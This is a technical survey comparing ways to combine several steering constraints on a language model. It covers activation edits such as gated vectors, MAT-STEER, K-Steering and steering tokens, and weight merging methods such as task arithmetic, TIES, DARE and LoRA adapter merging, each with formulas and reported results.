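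GEMS edits the output of each attention step before it joins the residual stream. Let m be the norm of that output and u its direction. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation makes the three vectors perpendicular to u and to one another, which gives e₁, e₂ and e₃. The edited output is

m(w₀u + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃),

where the squares of the weights add up to 1, so the norm stays at m. Deng set w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which leaves w₀ at 0.99. The edit is strongest at layer 14 and fades on either side. Even at its strongest, it moves the attention output by only 15 percent of its norm.

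Deng then gave the model 50 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with the three crisis vectors active.

| Condition | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46 |
| GEMS | 49 |
| GEMS without orthogonalisation | 46 |
| GEMS, accountability only | 48 |
| GEMS applied to whole layers | 2 |
| Plain addition | 2 |

The rise from 92 to 98 percent comes from three problems. On all three, the unsteered model got stuck in a loop until it ran out of its 8,000 tokens. Even if GEMS made no real difference, there would be a one in eight chance of all three changed results favouring it. The collapse under plain addition is far too large to be chance, and it depends steeply on strength. On Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity was 15 without steering, 22 at a total strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and about 80,000 at 0.3. Deng did not test plain addition at lower strengths on the mathematics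 problems.

The failure on whole layers shows that preserving the norm is not enough. Deng attributes this failure to the edit corrupting factual knowledge in the layer's feed-forward step. Editing a whole layer also makes a much larger change, because the same weights apply to the whole residual stream instead of one attention output.

GEMS may have preserved mathematical ability partly because it steered the model only weakly. Deng chose 50 tokens associated with each of six vectors, the three above and three for a moral dilemma. The average change in probability was under half a percentage point for all six vectors, and negative for two. For five of the six, though, the tokens became more likely in 70 to 88 percent of prompts, compared with an average of 48 percent for random vectors. In sample memos about the crisis, the model also took on more blame as Deng added vectors.

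### Whether the norm should stay fixed

The argument for preserving the norm is that activations at a given layer have nearly the same norm whatever the text. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) therefore treats activations as points on a sphere and restores the original norm after each edit. However, Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma.

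Rescaling the activation to its original norm after an ordinary addition made little difference to the results. The 20 percent larger norm that helped under strong rotation cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, but changed the steered behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The norm therefore seems to matter mainly for fluency.

They suggest this happens because a strongly steered concept crowds out everything else when the norm is fixed. At a cosine of 0.7, the concept takes up 49 percent of the activation's squared length. They steered one concept at a time, but two perpendicular concepts at that level would take up 98 percent. ORBIT avoids this crowding because it rotates only the part of the activation inside its subspace, but that part is often small, which limits what the rotation can change.

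### One direction for a joint target

All these rules start from vectors made for one attribute at a time. The insurer could instead collect replies that are both German and concise and make a single vector from them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight personality tendencies, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. It uses Jung's typology only as labels, since the typology has little scientific support.

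They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire that scores each tendency. For a pair of tendencies, they added the two scores, selected the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring characters, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the joint vector. They steered with only one joint vector, the one for exploring possibilities and checking logic, and it moved both scores in Llama-3.1-8B.

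Zai and colleagues then measured how well a weighted sum of the two single vectors could reproduce each joint vector. With the joint vector scaled to norm 1, the remainder had an average norm of 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. For unrelated pairs of single vectors, the averages were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively. They call the remainder substantial, but a norm of 0.38 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.92 between the joint vector and the best weighted sum.

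The best weights were often unequal. For checking logic and exploring possibilities in Llama, they were 0.93 and 0.25, so a plain sum would be a poorer match.

The method of choosing characters affects these figures. A character who scores high on both tendencies may be among the top ten for each single vector and for the joint one, which makes the vectors more alike. Adding the scores also includes characters with one very high score and one ordinary one, so the joint vector may not represent the combination of the two tendencies. With only ten characters on each side, some of the residual may be sampling error.

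Zai and colleagues did not test whether the weighted sum steers as well as the joint vector. On two of Postmus and Abreu's three composite tasks, a vector made directly for the task beat combined conceptors. But an operator with ten requirements would need 45 joint vectors to cover every pair and another 120 to cover every triple, each with its own set of example texts.

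## The case for training interventions together

The methods described so far make each vector separately and then combine the vectors by a rule. Some researchers argue that no rule can set the right strengths in advance, because each edit changes the activations that the other edits act on. A strength that works when German is the only constraint may be wrong once an edit for formality has changed the residual stream. These researchers train the edits together, with all of them active, so that training corrects for their effects on one another.

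When a gate sets an edit's strength as α = w·h + b, an earlier edit that shifts h by δ changes that strength by w·δ. Suppose a formality edit moves h by 4 along a unit direction whose dot product with the German gate's w is −0.3. The German edit's strength then falls by 1.2. Making the German and formality vectors orthogonal does not prevent this, because the overlap is between the formality vector and the German gate's w.

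### Three ways to train the gates

Gurgurov and colleagues tested this view on a large scale. They start from difference-in-means vectors, each made from 900 texts with the attribute and 900 without, and keep them fixed. Each attribute has a vector and a gate at every layer, so nobody has to choose a layer. All the gates at a layer use the same activation, and the model then adds the gated vectors together, so the order of the attributes makes no difference. They trained the gates in three ways:

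- **Separate:** They train each attribute's gates alone on 60 example replies, raising the probability that the steered model gives to the words of those replies. A penalty keeps the strengths near the constant value that works best for that model.
- **Sequential:** They keep the first attribute's gates fixed and train the second attribute's gates with both edits active.
- **Joint:** They start from the separately trained gates and train all of them at once, with every edit active.

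The experiments used nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and nine output languages. Seven attributes, each steered in two directions (such as formal and informal), gave 14 behaviours, which combined with the nine languages to make 126 language–behaviour pairs. The experiments also tested 108 triples, each with a language, a style and a safety-related behaviour. The score is a harmonic mean of the measures for each attribute and, for most behaviours, the relevance of the reply.

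The comparison included written instructions, constant-strength addition, ORBIT and K-Steering. K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025), uses the gradients of a trained classifier to steer the model.

| Method | Average score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 |
| Sequentially trained gates | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 |
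| Constant addition | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

### How much joint training adds

Separately trained gates score 64.8 and jointly trained gates score 82.5. Both use the same vectors, layers and formula, so the 17.7-point difference comes from the training. Sequential training gains 13.5 of those points by adjusting only one attribute's gates to the other's edit.

On Gemma-2-9B, separately trained gates combined badly. They averaged 84.0 on single attributes, slightly better than constant strengths at 82.6, but fell to 50.8 on pairs, well below constant addition at 64.7. Joint training raised the score on pairs to 82.5. A gate responds to changes in the activation, so another edit can disturb it, which cannot happen to a constant strength.

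Joint gates also get a second round of training, without the penalty on their strengths. This extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since Gurgurov and colleagues found that training single-attribute gates for longer did not improve them. But the starting point matters a lot. When joint training started from random values, it scored 72.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below the 73.3 for separate gates. On Llama-3.2-3B it scored 67.8, above the 61.6 for separate gates. Starting from the separately trained gates raised the two scores to 83.2 and 77.1. With runs of only 32 steps, joint training works best for adjusting gates that already work alone.

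On triples, joint gates scored at least 80 on every model, but their lead over prompting depends heavily on the behaviour. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, triples that combined humour with complying with harmful requests scored 83.0 with joint gates and 58.9 with prompting. With formality in place of humour, the scores were 87.7 and 59.4. The averages were much closer, at 86.2 and 84.6, across the nine kinds of triple that did not involve complying with harmful requests. An insurer would need only triples of this kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint gates also led on a combination without harmful requests, where pairing humour with a language scored about 80 with joint gates and 70 with prompting.

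Prompting also did better when users wrote in languages that were not used to train the gates. On requests in seven such languages, including Chinese and Portuguese, prompting averaged 79 for pairs of a language and a style, joint gates averaged 68, and constant addition scored 45.

### Knowledge, and what the gates do

The two Llama models averaged 70.7 percent on the knowledge tests without steering, 63.9 percent with pairs of jointly trained gates, and 41.6 percent with pairs of constant-strength edits. The constant-strength edits reduced the 8B model's score to 32.0 percent, about what guessing would give.

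Most of this protection comes from gating rather than joint training, because separately trained gates scored 62.1 percent. For triples, jointly trained gates scored 61.2 percent and separately trained gates 53.2, but joint training helped only the 8B model (66.5 against 48.3 percent) and slightly hurt the 3B model (55.8 against 58.1). Each figure for pairs or triples covers only four combinations, so these differences may not hold for others.

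Joint training also changes what the gates do. In Llama-3.1-8B, two separately trained gates had opposite signs 29 percent of the time across all layers and tokens. After joint training, this rose to 61 percent, and the gates were more often strong at the same time. When the signs are opposite, one edit pushes away from its own attribute. The German and formality vectors then act less independently and more as joint controls on the reply, so a gate trained in one combination may not work in another.

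Gurgurov and colleagues also divide the length of the combined edit by the sum of the two separate lengths. This ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.79 with joint training, which they treat as a sign of less cancellation. But two perpendicular edits of equal length have a ratio of 0.71, and the ratio is higher if their lengths differ. The small increase could therefore come from a larger difference in length between the two edits.

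### Whether the simpler methods had a fair test

Defenders of constant addition can object that Gurgurov and colleagues used the same strength at every layer. For the Llama models, they tried constant strengths from 0.25 to 1, and the typical activation had a norm of about 11.5. At a strength of 0.5, the additions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B could total 16 if the directions at different layers were aligned, and a second attribute could add as much again. They also tuned the strength for each attribute separately and kept it when combining two attributes, although Subbiah and colleagues found that halving such strengths can restore much of the coherence with little loss of style.

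Kang and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote this study, injected each vector only at a layer where it worked well. With this placement, adding vectors beat prompting on two of their three combinations. The two studies used two of the same models and some of the same attributes, but neither directly compared well-placed vectors with joint gates, so it is unknown how close the vectors would come to matching the gates. Still, the results suggest that 49.6 underestimates what adding vectors can achieve.

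ORBIT scored low here, although it beat constant addition in most of the tests that Ghasemi and colleagues ran. The attributes in those tests were tones and personality traits, whereas every pair here includes an output language. ORBIT averaged 77.9 when the target language was English, ahead of prompting (73.3) and separately trained gates (71.2), but only 22.4 when the target was Arabic. It therefore seems to be weak at changing the language rather than at combining attributes in general.

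These objections concern how far a well-tuned method without training would fall behind, which these experiments do not establish. The objections do not affect the comparison between separate and joint gates.

### The cost of training each combination

Twenty constraints make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each combination needs its own joint training. Ghasemi and colleagues object more broadly that trained methods need new data and retraining whenever the set of attributes changes.

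Joint training requires modest computing time. Once the single-attribute gates were ready, it took about 273 seconds per pair on one A100 data-centre chip. At that rate, all 190 pairs would take about 14 hours and all the triples another 87. Testing the results would take longer, and covering every subset of twenty constraints would require more than a million training runs.

As described, joint training also requires replies that show all the attributes together, such as formal replies in German. However, Gurgurov and colleagues state in an appendix that they reused the replies collected for the single behaviour, and they don't explain how they used those replies to train for the target language as well. If single-behaviour examples are enough, joint training requires much less data collection than the method's description implies.

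An insurer with one fixed set of requirements would need only one joint training run. The need for joint training matters more if staff or customers can switch requirements on and off. For any combination it had not trained jointly, the insurer would have to use separately trained gates, which scored below prompting.

### Training the vectors as well as the gates

MAT-STEER, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trains the vectors too. It edits the output of the attention step at one layer. For attributes t = 1 to T, the edited activation is

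h′ = h + Σ σ(wₜ·h + bₜ) θₜ,

where θₜ is the trained vector for attribute t, and the function σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The method then rescales h′ to the norm of h.

The gates act on each token separately. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the word "harmed" should trigger a strong edit against bias, while "the" should trigger almost none. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

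- **Alignment:** the difference between the edited activations of undesirable replies and the activations of desirable ones. This term compares whole distributions, so it does not need matched pairs of replies.
- **Preservation:** the squared gate values on desirable replies, so that the edit leaves them mostly alone.
- **Sparsity:** the gate values on undesirable replies, so that only a few vectors act strongly on any token.
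- **Orthogonality:** the squared cosine between each pair of vectors, so that they don't cancel or reinforce one another.

Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-STEER on truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 61.9 percent on truthfulness, from 48.1 to 57.6 on toxicity and from 51.8 to 60.3 on bias. Each test had its own questions and measured one attribute, so these scores do not show that a single reply would satisfy all three. A separate test rated each reply on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. MAT-STEER won between 56 and 74 percent of comparisons with nine other methods, but the reply with the higher average rating won each comparison, and an average can hide a poor result on one quality.

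On the truthfulness test, the alignment term alone scored 53.8 percent. Adding orthogonality raised the score to 54.4, while adding sparsity instead raised it to 56.7. Limiting where the vectors act therefore helped more on this test than making them perpendicular. Orthogonality might matter more on a test that scores several attributes in the same reply.

Gurgurov and colleagues had less success with MAT-STEER. When they tried to include it in their comparison, the second attribute often had little visible effect. They blame the difficulty of tuning several training objectives at once, and do not conclude that the method fails in general.

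### One classifier for many combinations

K-Steering avoids separate training for each combination. Oozeer and colleagues train one small neural network to recognise all the behaviours from an activation. It gives each behaviour a raw score, and the edit follows the gradient of these scores:

h′ = h − α∇L(h),

where L is the average score of the behaviours to avoid minus the average score of those wanted. To switch combinations, an operator changes which scores go into L. Only a behaviour that the classifier has never learned requires new training.

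K-Steering differs from ordinary addition because its network has hidden layers. If each score were a linear function of h, the gradient would be the same for every activation, and K-Steering would add a fixed vector. This affects how to interpret the score of 43.2 in the earlier comparison, because Gurgurov and colleagues describe their version as using a linear classifier. If they also took gradients of the raw scores, they tested something close to adding a fixed vector.

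Oozeer and colleagues tested six tones and ten debating styles in combinations of up to three. They used a second classifier, at the model's last layer, to measure how much the probability of the wanted behaviours rose. For tones in OLMo-2-7B, the average rise was 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three. With averaged steering vectors, the rises were 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04.

Much of the steep decline in these figures as tones are added comes from the measure used. The probabilities of the six tones add up to 1, so three wanted tones cannot average more than 1/3. The unsteered average over all combinations is 1/6, so the largest possible rises for one, two and three tones are 0.83, 0.33 and 0.17. K-Steering achieved 44, 63 and 54 percent of them.

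K-Steering's advantage over averaged vectors is less certain. Oozeer and colleagues picked the 15 cases in which the classifier measured the largest differences between the two methods, and had a language model rate the replies. Its ratings favoured the same method as the classifier's scores in 10 cases, including only two of the five with three behaviours. When they applied both methods at every layer, neither was clearly better. In Ghasemi and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, K-Steering with three tones scored 4.96 out of 10, below the unsteered model's 5.22.

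### A trained token for "and"

Radevski and colleagues train the ability to combine behaviours, so one training run can serve many combinations. Their method places trained vectors, called steering tokens, after the prompt. These work like extra words in the input, so the method does not edit activations inside the model.

Making a token for German involves running the same frozen model twice, once with a written instruction to answer in German and once with the token in its place. Training adjusts the token until the model gives similar probabilities to each next word in both cases. The behaviour tokens are then frozen, and a single composition token is trained to go between them and combine them, as the word "and" would. A penalty keeps it roughly perpendicular to the behaviour tokens, so that it does not become another behaviour token.

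The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on combinations that include at least one of the four behaviours held out from this training, but order variance, the gap between the best and worst order, covers all combinations.

| Method | Pairs: accuracy | Triples: accuracy | Pairs: order variance | Triples: order variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tokens alone | 62.1 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 55.8 |
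| With the ordinary word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| With the composition token | 76.9 | 59.5 | 5.3 | 25.5 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Composition token plus instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 15.2 |

The composition token improved accuracy on triples by 26 points over behaviour tokens alone, although it was trained only on pairs. It also did much better than the ordinary word "and". So one composition token can handle combinations it was not trained on, although Ghasemi and colleagues list steering tokens among the methods that need training for each combination. A new behaviour still needs its own token, and Radevski and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts for each one.

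On held-out triples, steering tokens did clearly better than written instructions in two Qwen models and SmolLM3, about the same in two Llama models, and worse in OLMo and Gemma. Using tokens and instructions together did better than instructions alone in all seven models. The steering-token scores are not comparable with the joint-gate scores, because the two studies tested different behaviours and the gate study did not include steering tokens.

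### How much the order still matters

Radevski and colleagues report that, with the composition token, changing the order of two behaviours altered accuracy by 5.3 points on average. With three behaviours, the gap between the best and worst order was 25.5 points. Elsewhere in the paper they give 4.1 and 21.2 for the same model and method, so the exact values are uncertain.

The gap should grow somewhat for triples, because a triple has six possible orders and a pair has two. If accuracy varied randomly across orders with a normal distribution, the gap would be about 2.2 times as large for triples. That would account for the increase from 7.8 to 18.1 with written instructions. For the composition token, it would account for an increase from 5.3 to only about 12, so the token does seem to become more sensitive to order when it combines three behaviours.

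Order variance on triples fell with model size, from 22.7 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 13.9 in the 14-billion one. Adding written instructions to the larger model reduced it further, to 6.2. Training the composition token on triples as well as pairs lowered order variance from 21.2 to 15.5 in the 8-billion-parameter model but raised it from 13.9 to 17.3 in the 14-billion one, where accuracy on held-out triples also fell from 68.0 to 63.9 percent.

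Radevski and colleagues found that steering tokens alone became unstable with four behaviours when the order changed, and they recommend adding written instructions. An operator with a fixed set of constraints could test every order and keep the best, but four constraints have 24 possible orders and five have 120.

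## The case for combining constraints in the weights

People who favour combining constraints in the weights train each constraint separately, record how the weights changed, and combine the changes. If the changes are summed, their order doesn't affect the result. This approach also lets training define each constraint. A steering vector has one direction and one strength, whereas fine-tuning can adjust millions of weights until the model's replies match a set of examples.

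Let θ be the weights of the starting model and θₜ its weights after fine-tuning on constraint t. The task vector is τₜ = θₜ − θ, and the combined model has the weights

θ + Σ λₜτₜ,

where λₜ sets the strength of each constraint. The insurer would fine-tune one copy of its model on German replies, one on concise replies and one on cautious replies. It would subtract the original weights from each copy and add the three differences to the original. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than the one it started from.

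### A weight change responds to the input

A linear layer computes y = Wx + c, where c is its bias. Adding a steering vector αv to the output gives Wx + (c + αv), which is the same as changing the bias, so the output shifts by the same vector for every input. Changing the weights by ΔW instead shifts the output by ΔWx, which depends on the input.

The simplest weight change is a rank-one matrix, ΔW = baᵀ, whose push for an input x is (a·x)b. The table uses a = (1, −1) and b = (0, 1).

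| Input x | Push from the fixed vector (0, 2) | Push from the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |

A rank-one weight change therefore adds a steering vector b, scaled by the gate a·x. The trained gates in the previous section had the same form plus a constant. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 adds eight such gated vectors for every weight matrix it modifies.

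If x̄ is the average input, the push splits into two parts:

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄).

The first part is a fixed vector, and the second varies with the input. Additive steering can reproduce only the first part. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes a more general first-order equivalence between weight updates and activation edits, but this equivalence is local and may fail when the changes are large.

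### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tested it on image classifiers and small language models. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs. Models made by adding the task vectors for two tasks kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the two specialised models. The best model made from all eight task vectors kept 91.2 percent.

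They also removed toxic behaviour from GPT-2 Large by fine-tuning it on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered toxic outputs less, to 1.8 percent.

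In the image experiments, each picture belonged to one task, so the merged model never had to apply two task vectors to the same input. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) formalises this separation as a condition called weight disentanglement. It requires the tasks to have non-overlapping inputs. On an input from task t, the merged model must behave as if only τₜ had been added, and on inputs from no task it must behave like the original model.

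They measured departures from this ideal by counting how often the merged model's answer differed from that of the model with only the relevant task vector. In CLIP, this error was small near the original weights and grew once the vectors' strengths went above 1. They found no disentanglement in networks with random weights, so it seems to come from pre-training. They also strengthened it by fine-tuning a linearised model, which replaces the network with its first-order approximation around θ. With all eight task vectors added, this raised the smallest CLIP model's accuracy from 71.4 to 76.5 percent.

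Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, ask what produces this property. In the linearised model, task j leaves task t alone if

τⱼ·J(x) = 0 for every input x of task t,

where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They prove that this holds if the two tasks rely on separate features in each layer. If they share a feature, both τⱼ and J(x) generally have nonzero entries there, and the product is unlikely to vanish. Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular.

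They show that the angles between columns of CLIP's weight matrices cluster at 90 degrees, and take this as evidence that pre-training already favours such a structure. But this is weak support, because random columns with several hundred entries would also lie within a few degrees of 90.

Weight disentanglement is also the wrong goal for the insurer. The requirements to answer in German, concisely and cautiously all apply to the same question about a deductible, so their inputs overlap completely. The insurer needs all three changes to take full effect on one input, so the interaction term between them should be close to zero. High accuracy on eight separate image tasks doesn't show that the interaction term is that small.

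### Sign conflicts, TIES and DARE

Two task vectors may change the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. **Trim:** Keep only the largest entries of each task vector, usually the top 20 percent, and set the rest to zero.
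2. **Elect a sign:** For each weight, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
3. **Merge:** Average the nonzero entries that have this sign and drop the others.

The example below has four weights, and the trimming step keeps the larger half of each vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Concise | −4 | 1 | −0.3 | 5 |
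| Plain sum | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| German, trimmed | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Concise, trimmed | −4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| TIES | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The two changes conflict at weight 1. The plain sum misses the German value by 4 and the concise value by 6. TIES matches the German value exactly but misses the concise one by 10, because it keeps the larger change, which may not be the more important one.

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a deletion rate of 50 percent, it doubles the remaining entries. One random draw might turn the German vector into (12, 0, 1, 0) and the concise vector into (0, 2, 0, 10), which no longer collide. The average over all draws is still the plain sum, so DARE makes collisions rarer without favouring either vector. At a rate of 90 percent, two changes to the same weight are both kept only 1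 percent of the time, but each kept change is ten times its original size.

This works well for a single model. With 90 percent of the changes deleted, each layer's activations still had an average cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the original fine-tuned model. Deleting changes without enlarging the remaining ones usually gave worse results.

The evidence for TIES is mixed. Yadav and colleagues found that it beat plain addition on language tasks when they tuned the strengths on validation data, scoring 76.9 percent against 73.3 in T5-large but only 73.9 against 73.2 in the smaller T5-base. Without validation data, it did worse than plain addition in T5-base, at 69.7 percent against 73.2. More recently, *First-Order Steering* compared merging methods on adapters for three writing styles in three language models, scoring each method by the percentage of replies that showed a requested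 style.

| Merging method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 78.2 |
| DARE, then sum | 78.5 |
| DARE, then TIES sign election | 77.8 |
| TIES | 60.9 |

DARE deleted 90 percent of each adapter and TIES deleted 80 percent, so deletion alone cannot explain why TIES did so much worse. A more likely reason is that TIES doesn't scale up the remaining weights, as DARE does. Sign election did little harm when applied after DARE, but DARE's deletions had left few sign conflicts to resolve.

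### Cross terms between LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter stores its weight change as a product BA of two thin matrices. To merge two adapters, one should add the products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. It is tempting to add the stored matrices instead, but this gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms are cross terms that neither adapter learned. In each adapter, A determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds to the output. The term B₂A₁ therefore makes the second adapter's kind of change in response to inputs that the first adapter responds to.

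Suppose A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), and let B₁ and B₂ be the same vectors written as columns. For the input (1, 0), adding the products gives (1, 0), which comes only from the first adapter. Adding the stored matrices first gives (1, 1), because it introduces the cross term B₂A₁. If the first adapter detects questions in German and the second makes replies shorter, this cross term would shorten the reply to any German question.

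The cross terms are also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both B₁ and A₁ leaves the first adapter unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but it reverses both cross terms. Two files that describe the same adapter could therefore give different merged models.

The sum of the products can have up to twice the rank of either adapter, so it may not fit into one adapter of the original size. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ stores it exactly.

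Adding products does not prevent interactions between layers. If the first adapter changes one linear layer by Δ and the second changes the next layer by Δ′, the merged model computes

(W′ + Δ′)(W + Δ)x,

which contains Δ′Δx. Neither adapter alone produces this term. It is the weight version of two activation edits at different layers, where the later edit acts on an activation that the earlier one has already changed.

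### Making adapters compatible

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives an example of two models that cannot be merged even though their task vectors are perpendicular. Each is a tiny network w₂·ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and both start from zero weights. The first has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so it gives a positive output for positive inputs. The second has w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, so it gives a positive output for negative inputs. The task vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a dot product of zero. Their sum is (0, 2), so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

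The paper's method, KnOTS, tries to express different adapters in common terms before merging. It places the weight changes side by side and applies a singular value decomposition, which factors them as

[ΔW₁, ΔW₂] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ].

The two adapters share the factor UΣ, but each has its own V (V₁ or V₂). KnOTS merges V₁ and V₂ with an existing method such as TIES, then multiplies the result by UΣ. If that method is plain addition, KnOTS makes no difference, because UΣ(V₁ᵀ + V₂ᵀ) equals ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. KnOTS can help only methods that delete entries or treat them unequally.

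KnOTS improved existing merging methods by up to 4.3 percent on image and language tasks. For the three writing styles in *First-Order Steering*, it raised the TIES score from 60.9 to 64.6 percent, but the plain sum scored 78.2 percent.

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, take a different approach and look at the activations that the adapters receive.

 For an activation h₁ from the first task, the merged layer computes

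(W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁.

The last term is the interference, and it is small if A₂h₁ is small. Their method, OSRM, records activations from the other tasks before training and starts A₂ in the directions where those activations are smallest. For example, if h₁ is typically about (5, 0.1), starting with A₂ = (0, 1) gives A₂h₁ = 0.1, whereas (1, 0) would give 5. Keeping A₂ fixed during training reduced accuracy on its own task, so they let it change, and it moved by at most about 14 percent.

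The OSRM paper merged eight adapters for language-understanding tasks in RoBERTa-large, an older model. OSRM raised the average score from 70.0 to 76.6 for plain addition and from 61.3 to 66.7 for TIES, while the separate adapters stayed at about 88. The highest merged score, 83.3, came from combining OSRM with a method that builds a different model for each task at run time. Building a model for each task does not help when one prompt belongs to every task.

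OSRM has the same problem with the insurer's constraints as weight disentanglement. If German and concision apply to the same prompts, their activations are largely the same, so a concision adapter that barely responds to the German task's activations will also barely respond to its own. In the example, B₂ would have to be 50 times as large to restore the push. OSRM also needs activations from the other tasks before training starts, so it cannot protect existing adapters against a constraint that the insurer adds later.

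### Merging many models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested how accuracy changes as more models are merged. They collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged 2 to 12 versions at a time and measured average accuracy on 16 standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original model in percentage points.

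| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

TSV-Merge keeps the main directions of each weight change and makes them perpendicular across models. Iso-C gives every direction in the summed change the same strength. Both methods performed worse as more models were added, although they are designed to reduce interference. They also moved the weights much further from the original, often a distance of 100 to 300 or more, whereas plain addition generally stayed below 50. Hitit and colleagues suggest that moving the weights this far erases knowledge from the original model.

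The small gain from plain addition doesn't show that twelve constraints can hold at once, because the benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, not whether the merged model keeps each version's speciality. The separate versions scored 1.1 points below the original on average, and Hitit and colleagues say plain addition succeeded because it effectively averages the versions' changes. Averaging could both remove harmful quirks and weaken the specialities. They ran TIES at a strength of 0.1, so it could do little to improve or harm the model.

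### Weight changes against activation edits

*First-Order Steering* offers the most direct comparison of adapters and steering vectors. It tested three styles, which were elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. For each style, GPT-5.5 rewrote the replies in about 10,000 conversations, and the rewritten conversations were used to train a rank-8 adapter and to make the steering vectors. The test covered all eight combinations of styles, with 100 replies for each.

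Summed adapters produced the requested styles 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for the best of five existing activation methods and 27.4 percent for difference in means. The gap was widest for analogies, which the adapters produced 74.2 percent of the time and none of the five methods produced more than 2.6 percent of the time. An analogy has to run through the whole reply and suit its subject, so this result is consistent with the idea that training can shape a behaviour more fully than one direction can.

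But the adapters changed every layer, while the activation methods edited only one. A second experiment removes this difference by converting the trained adapters into steering vectors at every layer. Each vector is the first-order change in a layer's activation as an adapter's strength rises from zero, averaged over many prompts. This keeps the fixed part of the adapter's effect and discards the part that varies with the input.

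| Model | Summed adapters | Converted to fixed vectors at all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 32.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 |

Fixed vectors kept most of the effect in Qwen but lost more than half of it in the other two models. That loss suggests that the response to the input matters a great deal, but poor scaling may explain some of it. In Mistral, fixed vectors scored 40.7 percent at a single layer, better than at every layer.

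A classifier checked each style separately, and the averages include replies for which only one style was requested, so the scores don't measure how often all three styles appeared together. The experiment also didn't measure whether the replies were relevant or coherent.

In the same work, the researchers also tested whether a plain sum of the adapters needs correcting. Their method, HeRD-Merging, adds a trained correction for every combination of styles, which acts only when all the styles in that combination are active. This raised the average from 78.2 to 79.9 percent. The small gain suggests that these three styles interfere little when their adapters are simply added, but the researchers had chosen styles that are independent in meaning.

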